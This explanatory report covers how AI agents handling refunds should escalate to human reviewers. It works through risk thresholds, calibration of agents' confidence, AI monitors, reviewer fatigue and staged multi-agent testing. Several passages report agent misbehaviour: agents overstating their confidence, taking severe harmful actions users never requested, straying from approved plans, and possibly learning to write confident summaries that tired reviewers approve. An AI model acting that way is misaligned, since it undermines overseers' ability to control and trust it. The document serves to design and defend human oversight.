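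Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for this in a model where an agent can hand its task to a stronger agent, which is right with probability q. Apart from the cost of finishing the task, the first agent should escalate when its own chance of being right is below q − c/L. For the refund firm, suppose reviewers overturn a share *h* of correct decisions, and each such mistake also costs L. The rule becomes

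p > (c/L + h) / (d + h)

| Loss from a wrong decision | Threshold if reviewers never overturn correct decisions | Threshold if they overturn 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| $150 | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| $500 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| $2,000 | 0.36% | 1.8% |

If reviewers overturn 1% of correct decisions, the threshold barely changes for small refunds but rises almost fivefold for a $2,000 refund. The firm could avoid most of this increase by holding a large refund when a reviewer objects, until a second person looks at it. A mistaken objection would then delay the refund, which costs far less than L.

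### What a monitor's flags are worth

The firm doesn't know the risk of each request, but a monitor can pick out the riskier ones. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. With 200 wrong and 9,800 correct decisions a day, it raises

200 × 0.9 + 9,800 × 0.05 = 180 + 490 = 670 flags

Only 27% of these flags are real errors, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The same monitor could easily look much better in a test. If half the decisions in the test were wrong, 95% of its flags would be real. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which gives the general version of this calculation, therefore warns that the share of errors has to be measured in normal work, not in tests with inserted errors.

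A flagged $60 refund has a 27% risk of being an error, above its 12% threshold, so the formula calls for reviewing all 670. Reviewers would correct 126 errors and leave 74, including the 20 that the monitor missed. This would take more than eight reviewers, but the firm has three, who can review 240 cases in total. If they chose cases at random, they would see about 64 real errors and correct 45, leaving 155.

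A monitor with a stricter test for flagging would raise fewer flags but miss more errors. Dai and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by explicitly weighing missed errors, false alarms, delays and reviewers' workload against one another. The $5 cost of a review covers only the workload. If making an honest customer wait costs another $2, the threshold for a $60 refund rises from 12% to 17%.

### Choosing 240 cases out of 670

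The reviewers can do much better than choosing at random. Suppose the flags fall into three groups:

| Flagged requests | Number | Share wrong | Average refund | Expected saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds, strong signs of error | 150 | 60% | $20 | $8.40 |
| Large refunds, some signs of error | 120 | 25% | $200 | $35.00 |
| Others | 400 | 15% | $50 | $5.25 |

The reviewers could start with the cases most likely to be wrong, or with those that have the highest expected loss, p × L.

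| Order of review | Errors corrected | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45 | $2,700 |
| Highest risk first | 79 | $4,400 |
| Highest expected loss first | 71 | $5,200 |

Ranking by expected loss avoids the most loss but corrects fewer errors than ranking by risk, so it does less to help the firm meet its 98% standard, which counts decisions rather than dollars. It also gives customers with small claims less protection. If the firm considers that unfair, it can add a fixed amount to L for every wronged customer.

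Limited capacity also raises the real cost of a review. Under the expected-loss ranking, the reviewers run out of time at cases worth $8.40 each, so reviewing a case worth $6 would displace a more valuable one. This effectively raises c to $8.40 and the threshold for a $60 refund to 20%. On a quiet day, the threshold would fall back to 12%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) similarly treats the cost of consulting an expert as varying with how busy the experts are.

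Some errors are also easier to correct than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by risk × repairability × impact, divided by the cost of review, which is essentially the basic rule with a different d for each case. Park, Kim and colleagues tested this score on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. With time to review a fifth of the answers, ranking by risk alone found about as many wrong answers as ranking by the full score, but only about 43 of those could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 102 for the full score.

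Using the fuller score left more serious errors unreviewed. In one run, it left out every answer that overstated the scope of a finding, because the evidence didn't point to a single correction. Park and colleagues gave credit only for correcting a wrong answer, not for withholding it. A refund reviewer who can't work out the right amount can still hold the payment, so the firm should count holding it as a success when it estimates d.

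### Why checks on every step add up

As with control charts, more checks mean more false alarms. If a monitor raises one on 1% of correct steps, and the alarms are independent, the chance that it interrupts a faultless 50-step task is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

For a five-step refund, false alarms would interrupt 4.9% of correct requests, or about 480 a day, which is twice what the three reviewers can handle. Interrupting only 5% of correct 50-step tasks would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step, and a monitor set to raise so few false alarms would probably miss more real errors. If the alarms cluster on a few unusual tasks, fewer tasks are interrupted, but some are interrupted repeatedly.

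It may be better to estimate the risk once, just before payment. Multiplying the agent's confidence at each step is a poor way to do this because errors at different steps may be linked. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time at each of two steps, and reports 90% confidence each time. It gets both steps right 81% of the time if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 80% if they never do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of up to 50 steps by four models and found that errors at different steps were linked. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Accurate estimates for single steps don't guarantee an accurate one for the whole request, so the firm should compare its estimates with final decisions.

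### How far to trust an agent's stated confidence

The easiest way to get p is to ask the agent how sure it is. Its stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that the agent is right in 90% of the cases where it says "90%". Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaging the gaps. This average is called the expected calibration error.

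On long tasks, the gaps can be very large. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the chance that finished solutions to 100 programming tasks were correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a newer model to choose open mathematical problems it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to estimate that chance for each.

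| Model | Task | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Programming | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematical problems | 62% | 10% |

The last row may exaggerate the model's general overconfidence, because asking it to pick problems it expected to solve makes it more likely to pick ones it had overrated. The model did tend to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to solve.

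Models differ in whether they overestimate or underestimate their own performance. In *AgentTime* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points, but Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points. A firm that had learned to adjust Opus 4.8's estimates downward would make Opus 5's less accurate by applying the same adjustment.

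Models do better on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an average gap of about 7 percentage points, close to the one human tester's 5. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was right on 95% of the 97 answers it gave with a stated confidence of 90% or more, but on only 65% of the 20 it gave with 80% to 89%. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for nearly all its answers, so its stated confidence is of little use for ranking them.

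The firm can correct for a steady bias by recalibrating. It collects finished requests whose correct outcome it knows, groups them by the agents' stated confidence and replaces each stated figure with the group's actual accuracy. If agents were right in 340 of 400 cases where they said "95%", the firm should read "95%" as 85%. The risk of error is then 15% rather than 5%, so a $60 refund goes to a reviewer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar view, that agents' confidence helps to rank cases but isn't a probability until someone recalibrates it.

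Recalibration can't add information that was missing from the agent's original confidence estimates. Kaddour and colleagues found that recalibration could reduce GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Yet a correct solution received a higher estimate than an incorrect one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that says "35%" about every task is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 35% of the time, but its estimates are useless for deciding which tasks to review.

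Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect solutions about equally. For the other two, it seemed to lower them more for incorrect solutions, though this could be chance. Training may help more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes rewarding a small model when its confidence at each step matched the final outcome. This cut the model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

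Even with a good estimate, an agent may apply the wrong threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated more than half the time only when the stated accuracy was below about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so below 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating, and letting it reason longer, raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. Software can compare two numbers without such mistakes, so the firm should let software apply the threshold and use the agent only to estimate the risk.

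Shaikh proves that the extra cost of a poor escalation policy depends on how badly calibrated the estimate is, and argues that improving calibration matters more than refining the decision rule. For expensive cases, however, the firm may not be able to estimate the error rate accurately enough. To show with 95% confidence that a group of requests has an error rate below 0.36%, it would need to check about 840 cases and find no errors.

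### Learning to defer

The basic rule uses one value of d, but reviewers may be good at reading receipts and poor at judging whether a parcel arrived damaged. Suppose agents are wrong about 20% of $60 claims of each kind, and reviewers correct 90% of the receipt errors but only 10% of the damage errors. A review then saves an average of $10.80 on a receipt claim and $1.20 on a damage claim. Only the receipt claim is worth escalating, even though both carry the same risk.

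Learning-to-defer methods estimate such differences from past cases. A program learns whether to use the model's answer or pass the case to an expert. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, 2026) gives the example of a medical model that diagnoses straightforward cases and leaves ambiguous ones to a clinician. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats consulting an expert as worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. This is the same comparison as p × L × d > c, except that the program learns the left-hand side for each kind of case and each expert.

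These methods need a lot of suitable data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the training cases are labelled with the right answer, that the experts' answers are recorded too, and that conditions stay the same. The refund firm's reviewers see only escalated requests, so it would have no record of how they would have decided the others. It could fix this by sending them a small random sample of all requests. If two of the three reviewers then left, much of the data would describe people who no longer worked there.

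Some newer methods, including Dang's, keep learning while the system runs and allow for experts whose availability changes. For a firm with three reviewers, estimating d separately for each main kind of request would probably provide most of the benefit.

### Conformal risk control

Sometimes a firm can't say what an error costs but can say how many it will accept. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, turns such a limit into a threshold. The refund firm could use it as follows:

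1. Collect *n* past requests with known correct outcomes, along with the agents' confidence in each decision.
2. Count a loss of 1 for each wrong decision that would go through without a review, and 0 for everything else.
3. Choose α, the highest acceptable average loss.
4. Start by reviewing everything, then relax the threshold for as long as (total loss + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than α.

With 999 past requests and α = 1%, the firm can relax the threshold until nine wrong decisions would go unreviewed. The formula adds 1 to the error count, as if the next request were also an error. With fewer than 99 past requests, no threshold meets the 1% limit, and the firm has to review every request.

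The firm then has a guarantee that the expected loss on the next request is at most α. This holds even if the agents' confidence scores are badly calibrated, though poor scores lead to more reviews. The guarantee relies on two assumptions. A more cautious threshold must never increase the loss, which is true of the loss defined here. Past and future requests must also be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. A new fraud scheme or refund policy would violate this second assumption.

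The guarantee also applies only on average, so errors could still be concentrated among gifts and partial refunds. α is a share of all requests, including those the agents escalate. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 cases and gets two of them wrong, which is an error rate of 2% across all cases but 20% among those it accepted.

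*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method, conformal prediction, to three models that debated multiple-choice questions. The method produces a set of plausible answers that should include the correct one in a chosen share of cases. The system acted if the set contained exactly one answer and escalated otherwise. The models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 586 cases, and the rule would have escalated 82% of these. Simple thresholds on the models' stated probabilities did about as well, so the conformal method's main advantage was its guarantee of how often the set would include the correct answer.

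Interaction between agents can break that guarantee. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set a threshold using models that answered alone. The share of answer sets containing the correct answer fell from 90% to 74% once the models saw peers agree on a wrong one. The questions were the same, but the models gave the correct answers lower scores, so the cases used to set the threshold no longer represented the later ones. Reid and colleagues list this kind of conformity among the risks of connecting agents.

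The refund firm would have the same problem if it set its threshold on Monday and let Tuesday's agents read Monday's accepted cases. One bad decision could then affect many later ones. The firm should calibrate with all the agents working together as they will in practice, and keep the requests separate where it can. It should also recalibrate whenever it changes the model, the prompt or what the agents can read.

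### When a fixed rule should replace the formula

Some losses have no agreed price. If an agent sends a customer's new address to a violent former partner, no refund can compensate for it. Many such actions also can't be undone. As Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation can't on its own take back data once another organisation has it. A firm may therefore prefer a fixed rule, such as having a person approve every request to send order details to a new email address, however confident the agent is.

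Defenders of the formula can reply that a fixed rule also puts a price on preventing harm, but leaves it unstated. Suppose the firm gets 40 such requests a day, and one in 100,000 would lead to serious harm without a review. The reviews cost $200 a day, and a harmful request would arrive about once in 2,500 days, so the firm spends about $500,000 on reviews for each harmful request. Because reviewers catch 70% of them, each harm prevented costs about $714,000. That may be worth the money, but removing the agents' access to addresses might prevent more harm for less. The rule also takes up a sixth of the reviewers' time. And people can exploit a fixed limit once they discover it, for example by claiming $499 when reviews start at $500.

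The main argument for a fixed rule is that nobody can measure the risks accurately enough to apply a calculated threshold. If the loss is somewhere between $100,000 and $10 million, the threshold is between 0.007% and 0.00007%. Even the higher figure would take about 42,000 error-free cases to verify, and none of the studies of stated confidence comes close to showing that agents can judge risks this small. A business that one disaster would close also can't rely on an average loss, because it wouldn't survive to make up the loss over thousands of later cases. Someone who deceives an agent may also make it more confident, so a confidence threshold can fail when the firm most needs it.

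The formula and a fixed rule often lead to the same decisions in practice. When the possible loss is enormous and the risk is uncertain, the formula sends nearly every case to review. A fixed rule does the same without giving a false impression of precision.

Reversible actions are better suited to a confidence threshold. Safin and Balta describe a public organisation whose agents sorted incoming documents and emailed them to the responsible department. At first, a person approved every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers dropped this checkpoint and sent only low-confidence documents to an expert. The recipients were people, who could notice a misdirected document. Safin and Balta say that if the agents had written directly to official records, the design should have saved each change as a draft first.

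The approaches do disagree about a $2,000 refund that the monitor hasn't flagged. Across all unflagged requests, 20 of 9,330 decisions are wrong, a risk of about 0.2%. This is below the basic rule's 0.36% threshold, so under the formula the agent could pay the refund. Under the firm's $500 limit, it goes to a person. But the 0.2% comes mostly from small refunds, and large ones may attract more fraud. If the true risk for large refunds were 0.4%, they would also go to a person under the formula. The firm should therefore keep the limit until it has checked enough large refunds to know their error rate.

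## Matching escalations to what human reviewers can handle

The threshold calculation assumes that reviewers correct 70% of the wrong decisions they see, however many cases they have already read that day. If the refund firm's three reviewers try to clear all 670 of a day's flags, their 24 combined working hours allow a little over two minutes per flag. If hurrying lowers the share they correct to 20%, they will fix 36 of the 180 real errors. They would have fixed 45 by picking 240 flags at random and spending six minutes on each. The managers might not notice that fewer errors were being fixed, because the queue would be empty every evening.

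### Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine parts of a job and leave the operator to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens. But people are bad at watching a process in which little happens, and they gradually lose the skill to take over when they no longer run it by hand, so better automation leaves them less prepared for a failure.

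Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe several ways it can happen. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view (anchoring). People also tire of repeated approval requests (approval fatigue). Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts too, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

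A refund reviewer could easily do the same. If a flag arrives with the note "refused, 34 days since delivery", the reviewer may check that 34 is more than 30 and never open the courier's record to see whether the delivery date is right.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how well people catch a dangerous request among routine ones. The study had 1,053 paid testers use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

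The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Refund reviewers also have no other work competing for their attention. This probably matters, because Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people overlooked failures of reliable automation mainly when they had other tasks to do at the same time. Even so, the decline within a session suggests that the eightieth case of the day may not get the same attention as the first.

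Studies of other professions suggest that automation can affect people's judgment and skills. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study which found that flight-deck automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills. There is less direct evidence that supervising AI agents has the same effects over years, since few people have done it for that long.

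Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, just as users learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. They add that the problem could get worse if developers train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The refund firm can avoid this risk by not treating a reviewer's approval as proof that a decision was right.

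### How many robots one person can manage

Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can manage from two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can be left alone before its work suffers. Interaction time, IT, is how long each intervention takes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced the resulting measure, called fan-out:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

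If a robot can be left alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can help five other robots in those ten minutes, so the fan-out is six.

The refund firm can make the same estimate. Suppose its reviewers work successive eight-hour shifts, so that one is always on duty. If the firm escalates 240 cases a day, each of the forty instances needs a six-minute review about every 240 minutes. It runs alone for the other 234, and the fan-out is

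234 / 6 + 1 = 40

If the firm escalated all 670 flags, each instance would need a review every 86 minutes, and one reviewer could manage only about 14 instances.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that agents need help one at a time and at regular intervals, which they often don't. If an ambiguous rule stopped all forty instances at once, the last would wait nearly four hours. The formula also leaves out the time people need to remember what each robot was doing. Adding one minute for this lowers the fan-out in the first example from six to about four.

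Fan-out is even less suitable for swarms. It treats each robot as a separate job, but one command can direct hundreds of robots, and helping one can change what its neighbours need. It also assumes that performance declines while nobody intervenes, but a swarm that is still settling after a command does better if the operator leaves it alone. Researchers are still revising the estimate for ordinary teams of robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that is more accurate than earlier ones, which commonly relied on neglect time.

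### One commander and more than 100 vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested much larger groups in a programme that sent drones and ground robots into mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They measured the workload of two commanders who took turns directing their team's swarm during the final trials in November 2021. On the main days of data collection, a commander working alone had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, though they were not all active at once.

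The commander wore a virtual reality headset and seldom steered individual vehicles. Most commands assigned a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software could choose which vehicles to send. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones flew back when their batteries ran low. The team also prepared mission plans in advance, so the commander could launch dozens of vehicles with one command.

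Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, which occurred in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%. The longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

Overload was much more common when something went wrong or the commander was in a hurry. On a day when important visitors came to watch, one commander launched as many vehicles as possible at the start. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. Workload peaked when the commander was trying to free vehicles that blocked one another or work out which ones could still carry out orders. The longest spell of overload came after most visitors had left, while the commander was checking which vehicles were still active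 and which needed new batteries.

The result may not apply to ordinary operators. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, and other people changed batteries and watched for safety problems. The headset couldn't track eye movements, so Adams and colleagues used a model's average for visual workload. The two commanders worked together on the largest fleet, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams calls the work a first step rather than a final solution.

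A manageable workload also doesn't guarantee good judgement. The trials show that one well-trained person can direct a large swarm through a mission, but Adams and colleagues did not measure how many of the vehicles' mistakes a commander would notice. Refund reviewers judge cases one by one, which is closer to the work that overloaded the commanders than to launching a prepared plan.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

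Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code in everyday use. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after each user message), compared with 5% for new users.

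Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* interprets this as a deliberate shift from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let 91% of turns run without interrupting.

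The study shows that people who use automatic approval haven't necessarily stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show that they are supervising safely, because it counts interruptions rather than the mistakes users missed. New users have less need to interrupt because they can reject an action at the prompt. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time for something to go wrong in each turn. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they had never liked.

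Anthropic's later article has some evidence about harm in a different setup, auto mode, where an AI check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weak evidence about users who approve everything with no check. People also choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

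### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have decades of experience with operators receiving more warnings than they can handle. On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and for several hours operators received an alarm every two or three seconds, with the warnings they needed hidden among hundreds of others. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes how several of them failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overflowed and led to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms.

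Widely used guidance from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, recommends no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* says that even ten alarms in ten minutes is manageable only for short periods and if the alarms are simple. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives 12 an hour as the long-term maximum. It says such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guidance. The targets have held up over years of use in plants, but they are not precise limits from controlled experiments.

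If three reviewers shared 670 flags over eight hours, each would get about 28 an hour, more than twice that maximum. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case can handle ten an hour. The comparison with plant operators is rough, because they have to run the plant while answering alarms, whereas refund reviewers have no other job but may need longer for each case.

The quality of alarms matters as well as their number. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, requires that operators have enough time to carry out a defined response. A flag that reads "unusual request" doesn't meet this standard. A better flag would read "Check whether the courier's delivery date matches the date on the form" and link to both records.

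HSE's *Control systems* typically assumes that, even in a well-designed system, an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. With exceptional care over design, instructions and training, a failure rate of one in a hundred may be possible. The refund firm should therefore doubt any plan that relies on its reviewers to catch 99.9% of dangerous cases.

### A review-capacity budget

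A review-capacity budget limits how many cases people are asked to judge in a given period. The firm sets it before choosing the threshold, starting from the time its reviewers actually have. The figure of 240 cases a day used so far allows three people to work for eight hours without a single break. A more realistic budget might look like this:

| Use of reviewers' time | Equivalent number of cases a day |
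|---|---|
| Escalated requests | 120 |
| Random checks of finished decisions | 50 |
| Seeded errors | 10 |
| Breaks | 30 |
| Reserve for busy days | 30 |
| Total | 240 |

The random checks can also help reviewers keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and having people record their own decision before they see the agent's, which prevents anchoring. A reviewer does both by deciding 50 ordinary requests from the original records before looking at the agent's answers.

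Halving the number of escalations costs the firm relatively little money. Reviewing the 120 flagged requests for large refunds fits the budget exactly and avoids losses of $4,200 a day. Reviewing 240 cases in order of expected loss would avoid $5,200 a day, but only if the reviewers stayed equally careful without any breaks. However, with 120 cases, reviewers would correct about 21 errors a day instead of 71, so the firm may have to improve the agents to meet its accuracy standard.

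The firm also has to decide what the system does when escalations exceed the budget. It could use these rules:

1. Use the reserve for the next 30 cases.
2. If more arrive, look for a shared cause. If 200 customers want to return the same faulty kettle, a person can make one decision for all of them.
3. Hold payment on the remaining cases, and give reviewers those with the highest expected loss first.
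4. If more than 150 cases are waiting, stop the agents from starting new requests of the kind that is causing the backlog, and tell customers to expect a delay.
5. Lift the restriction when fewer than 75 are waiting.

The gap between the last two numbers stops the restriction from switching on and off every few minutes. Process plants use the same kind of gap to define alarm floods. In an example from IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, a flood starts when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends only when there are fewer than five.

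Nothing in these rules asks reviewers to work faster, and doubtful claims stay unpaid however long the queue gets.

### Fewer approvals, better filters, more reviewers or fewer agents

Asking people to approve fewer but more important actions makes sense because they seem to think harder about those. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety. Still, a plan gives the user more to disagree with than the fortieth request to run a command. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Claude Code's developers review critical changes by hand and increasingly leave the outer layers of the product to automated review.

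The weakness of this approach is that an agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that programmers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. After a person approves a plan, software should therefore check that the agent's actions stay within it.

Using AI monitors to filter cases has the strongest quantitative evidence. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, or 89.0%, and didn't get worse as sessions went on. Testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed. Having a person approve every command as well, and blocking any that either the person or the check rejected, would have added hundreds of interruptions and raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

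But these commands were clearly dangerous, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works. Subtler cases are harder, and the checkers in Cursor and similar products can approve actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, which is a simple escalation threshold. A filter leaves people with only the unusual cases, so they also need to review some ordinary ones to stay in practice.

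Adding reviewers doesn't require the firm to trust another model. People also vary more than copies of one model do, and a larger team leaves time for breaks and rotation. A fourth reviewer would cost the refund firm $400 a day and could take 70 more cases after breaks. Reviewing each of the next most valuable flags would save $8.40, so the fourth reviewer would save $588 a day. A fifth would save as much, but a sixth would save only about $399 because few of those flags would be left, so the firm should hire only two more people.

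A firm that hires more reviewers should give the new ones separate cases, not have reviewers check one another's. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, tested crews in a simulated cockpit and found that two people made about as many errors from over-relying on automation as one person did. Hiring also can't keep up if the number of agents grows quickly, since a firm can start a thousand agents in an afternoon but needs weeks to train a reviewer.

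That difference in speed is the best argument for capping the number of agents. Osmani points out in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that starting an agent takes a keystroke, but somebody still has to check its work and reconcile it with the other agents' work. A cap is easy to enforce, and it limits how much can go wrong before anyone notices. It also works against a strong incentive to run more agents. Danjou argues in *The human is the new bottleneck* that because agents cost cents and attention is scarce, it is rational to run as many agents as one's attention can absorb. People who try this may not find their limit until they have passed it.

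The argument against a cap is that the number of agents is a poor measure of the work they create for people. DARPA's commanders could direct more than 100 vehicles when things went smoothly, but a few stuck vehicles overloaded them. The refund firm's flags depend on the number of requests, so twenty instances working twice as fast would produce the same 670 flags a day as forty do now. For people to review every flag within the budget of 120, the firm would have to limit its agents to about 1,800 requests a day and would need around 100 clerks to handle the other 8,200.

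Capping the number of agents is most useful when each agent creates its own checking work, as in programming, or when agents can affect one another in ways nobody has tested. For the refund firm, capping the number of requests the agents handle makes more sense, with the cap raised only as the share that needs review falls. If clearer rules halved the number of flags per request, the agents could handle twice as many requests with the same reviewers.

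## Testing, approving and revising the settings

Many of the refund firm's settings rest on its managers' assumptions that reviewers correct 70% of the wrong decisions they see, that the lead agent will notice 80 claims for parcels to one address, and that payments will stop at $45,000 an hour. The managers can check these assumptions before the agents handle real money, but only by testing the whole group of agents together with the software and people around it.

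### Why single-agent tests aren't enough

A group of agents can fail even when each agent passes its own test. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each works as intended, but together they would promise customers refunds that are then blocked. Reid and colleagues add that such failures often appear only after several rounds of interaction, so a test that asks each agent one question is likely to miss them.

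Testing robots one at a time also doesn't show how they will behave as a group. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, considers drones that each map part of a large area. If one drops out, a resilient swarm divides its part among the rest. Flying one drone shows how well it maps, but not whether the others would cover a gap or whether five of them would all go to the same one.

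Testing the whole group takes more work than testing a single agent. Reid and colleagues point out that each added agent multiplies the number of possible situations, and that two runs from the same starting point can end differently, so testers have to repeat each test. Single-agent tests are still useful for finding the cause after the group fails.

### From simulation to full use

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from Reid and colleagues' institute, recommends testing in stages of increasing realism, using each stage to check the findings of the one before. If two stages give different results, people should find out why before they continue. The refund firm could use five stages.

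In a simulation, the firm connects the agents to a copy of the payment system and to simulated customers. Reid and colleagues advise starting with few agents and few permitted actions, so the firm might begin with four instances and work up to forty. It can plant the 80 linked claims in a simulated day and rerun that day many times.

**Fault injection.** Testers then break things on purpose. Reid and colleagues suggest corrupted outputs, contradictory tool results, malformed messages, delays and missing agents. Each fault needs an expected outcome, which the firm writes down beforehand:

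| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The form and the courier's record give different delivery dates | The agent stops and asks |
| The payment system pays but sends no confirmation | The customer still gets only one refund |
| An instance loses access to payments but keeps claiming requests | Software pauses it and releases its requests |
| The lead agent is unavailable | Approved refunds stay on hold |
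| No reviewer answers | The refund stays unpaid and goes to a second reviewer |

The testers also measure whether the group contains the fault or amplifies it. If they insert 10 wrong dates and find 2 wrong decisions, the group has contained most of the damage. If they find 60 wrong decisions, perhaps because one agent copied a wrong date into notes that others read, the group has amplified the fault sixfold.

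Limits on access need testing too. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel tested whether a property company's agents would leak data between departments. Its testers logged in with seven user accounts and gradually steered conversations towards information that each account was not allowed to see. They also offered partly correct guesses to see whether the system would complete them. A tester at the refund firm could give an agent another customer's street and ask it to confirm the house number.

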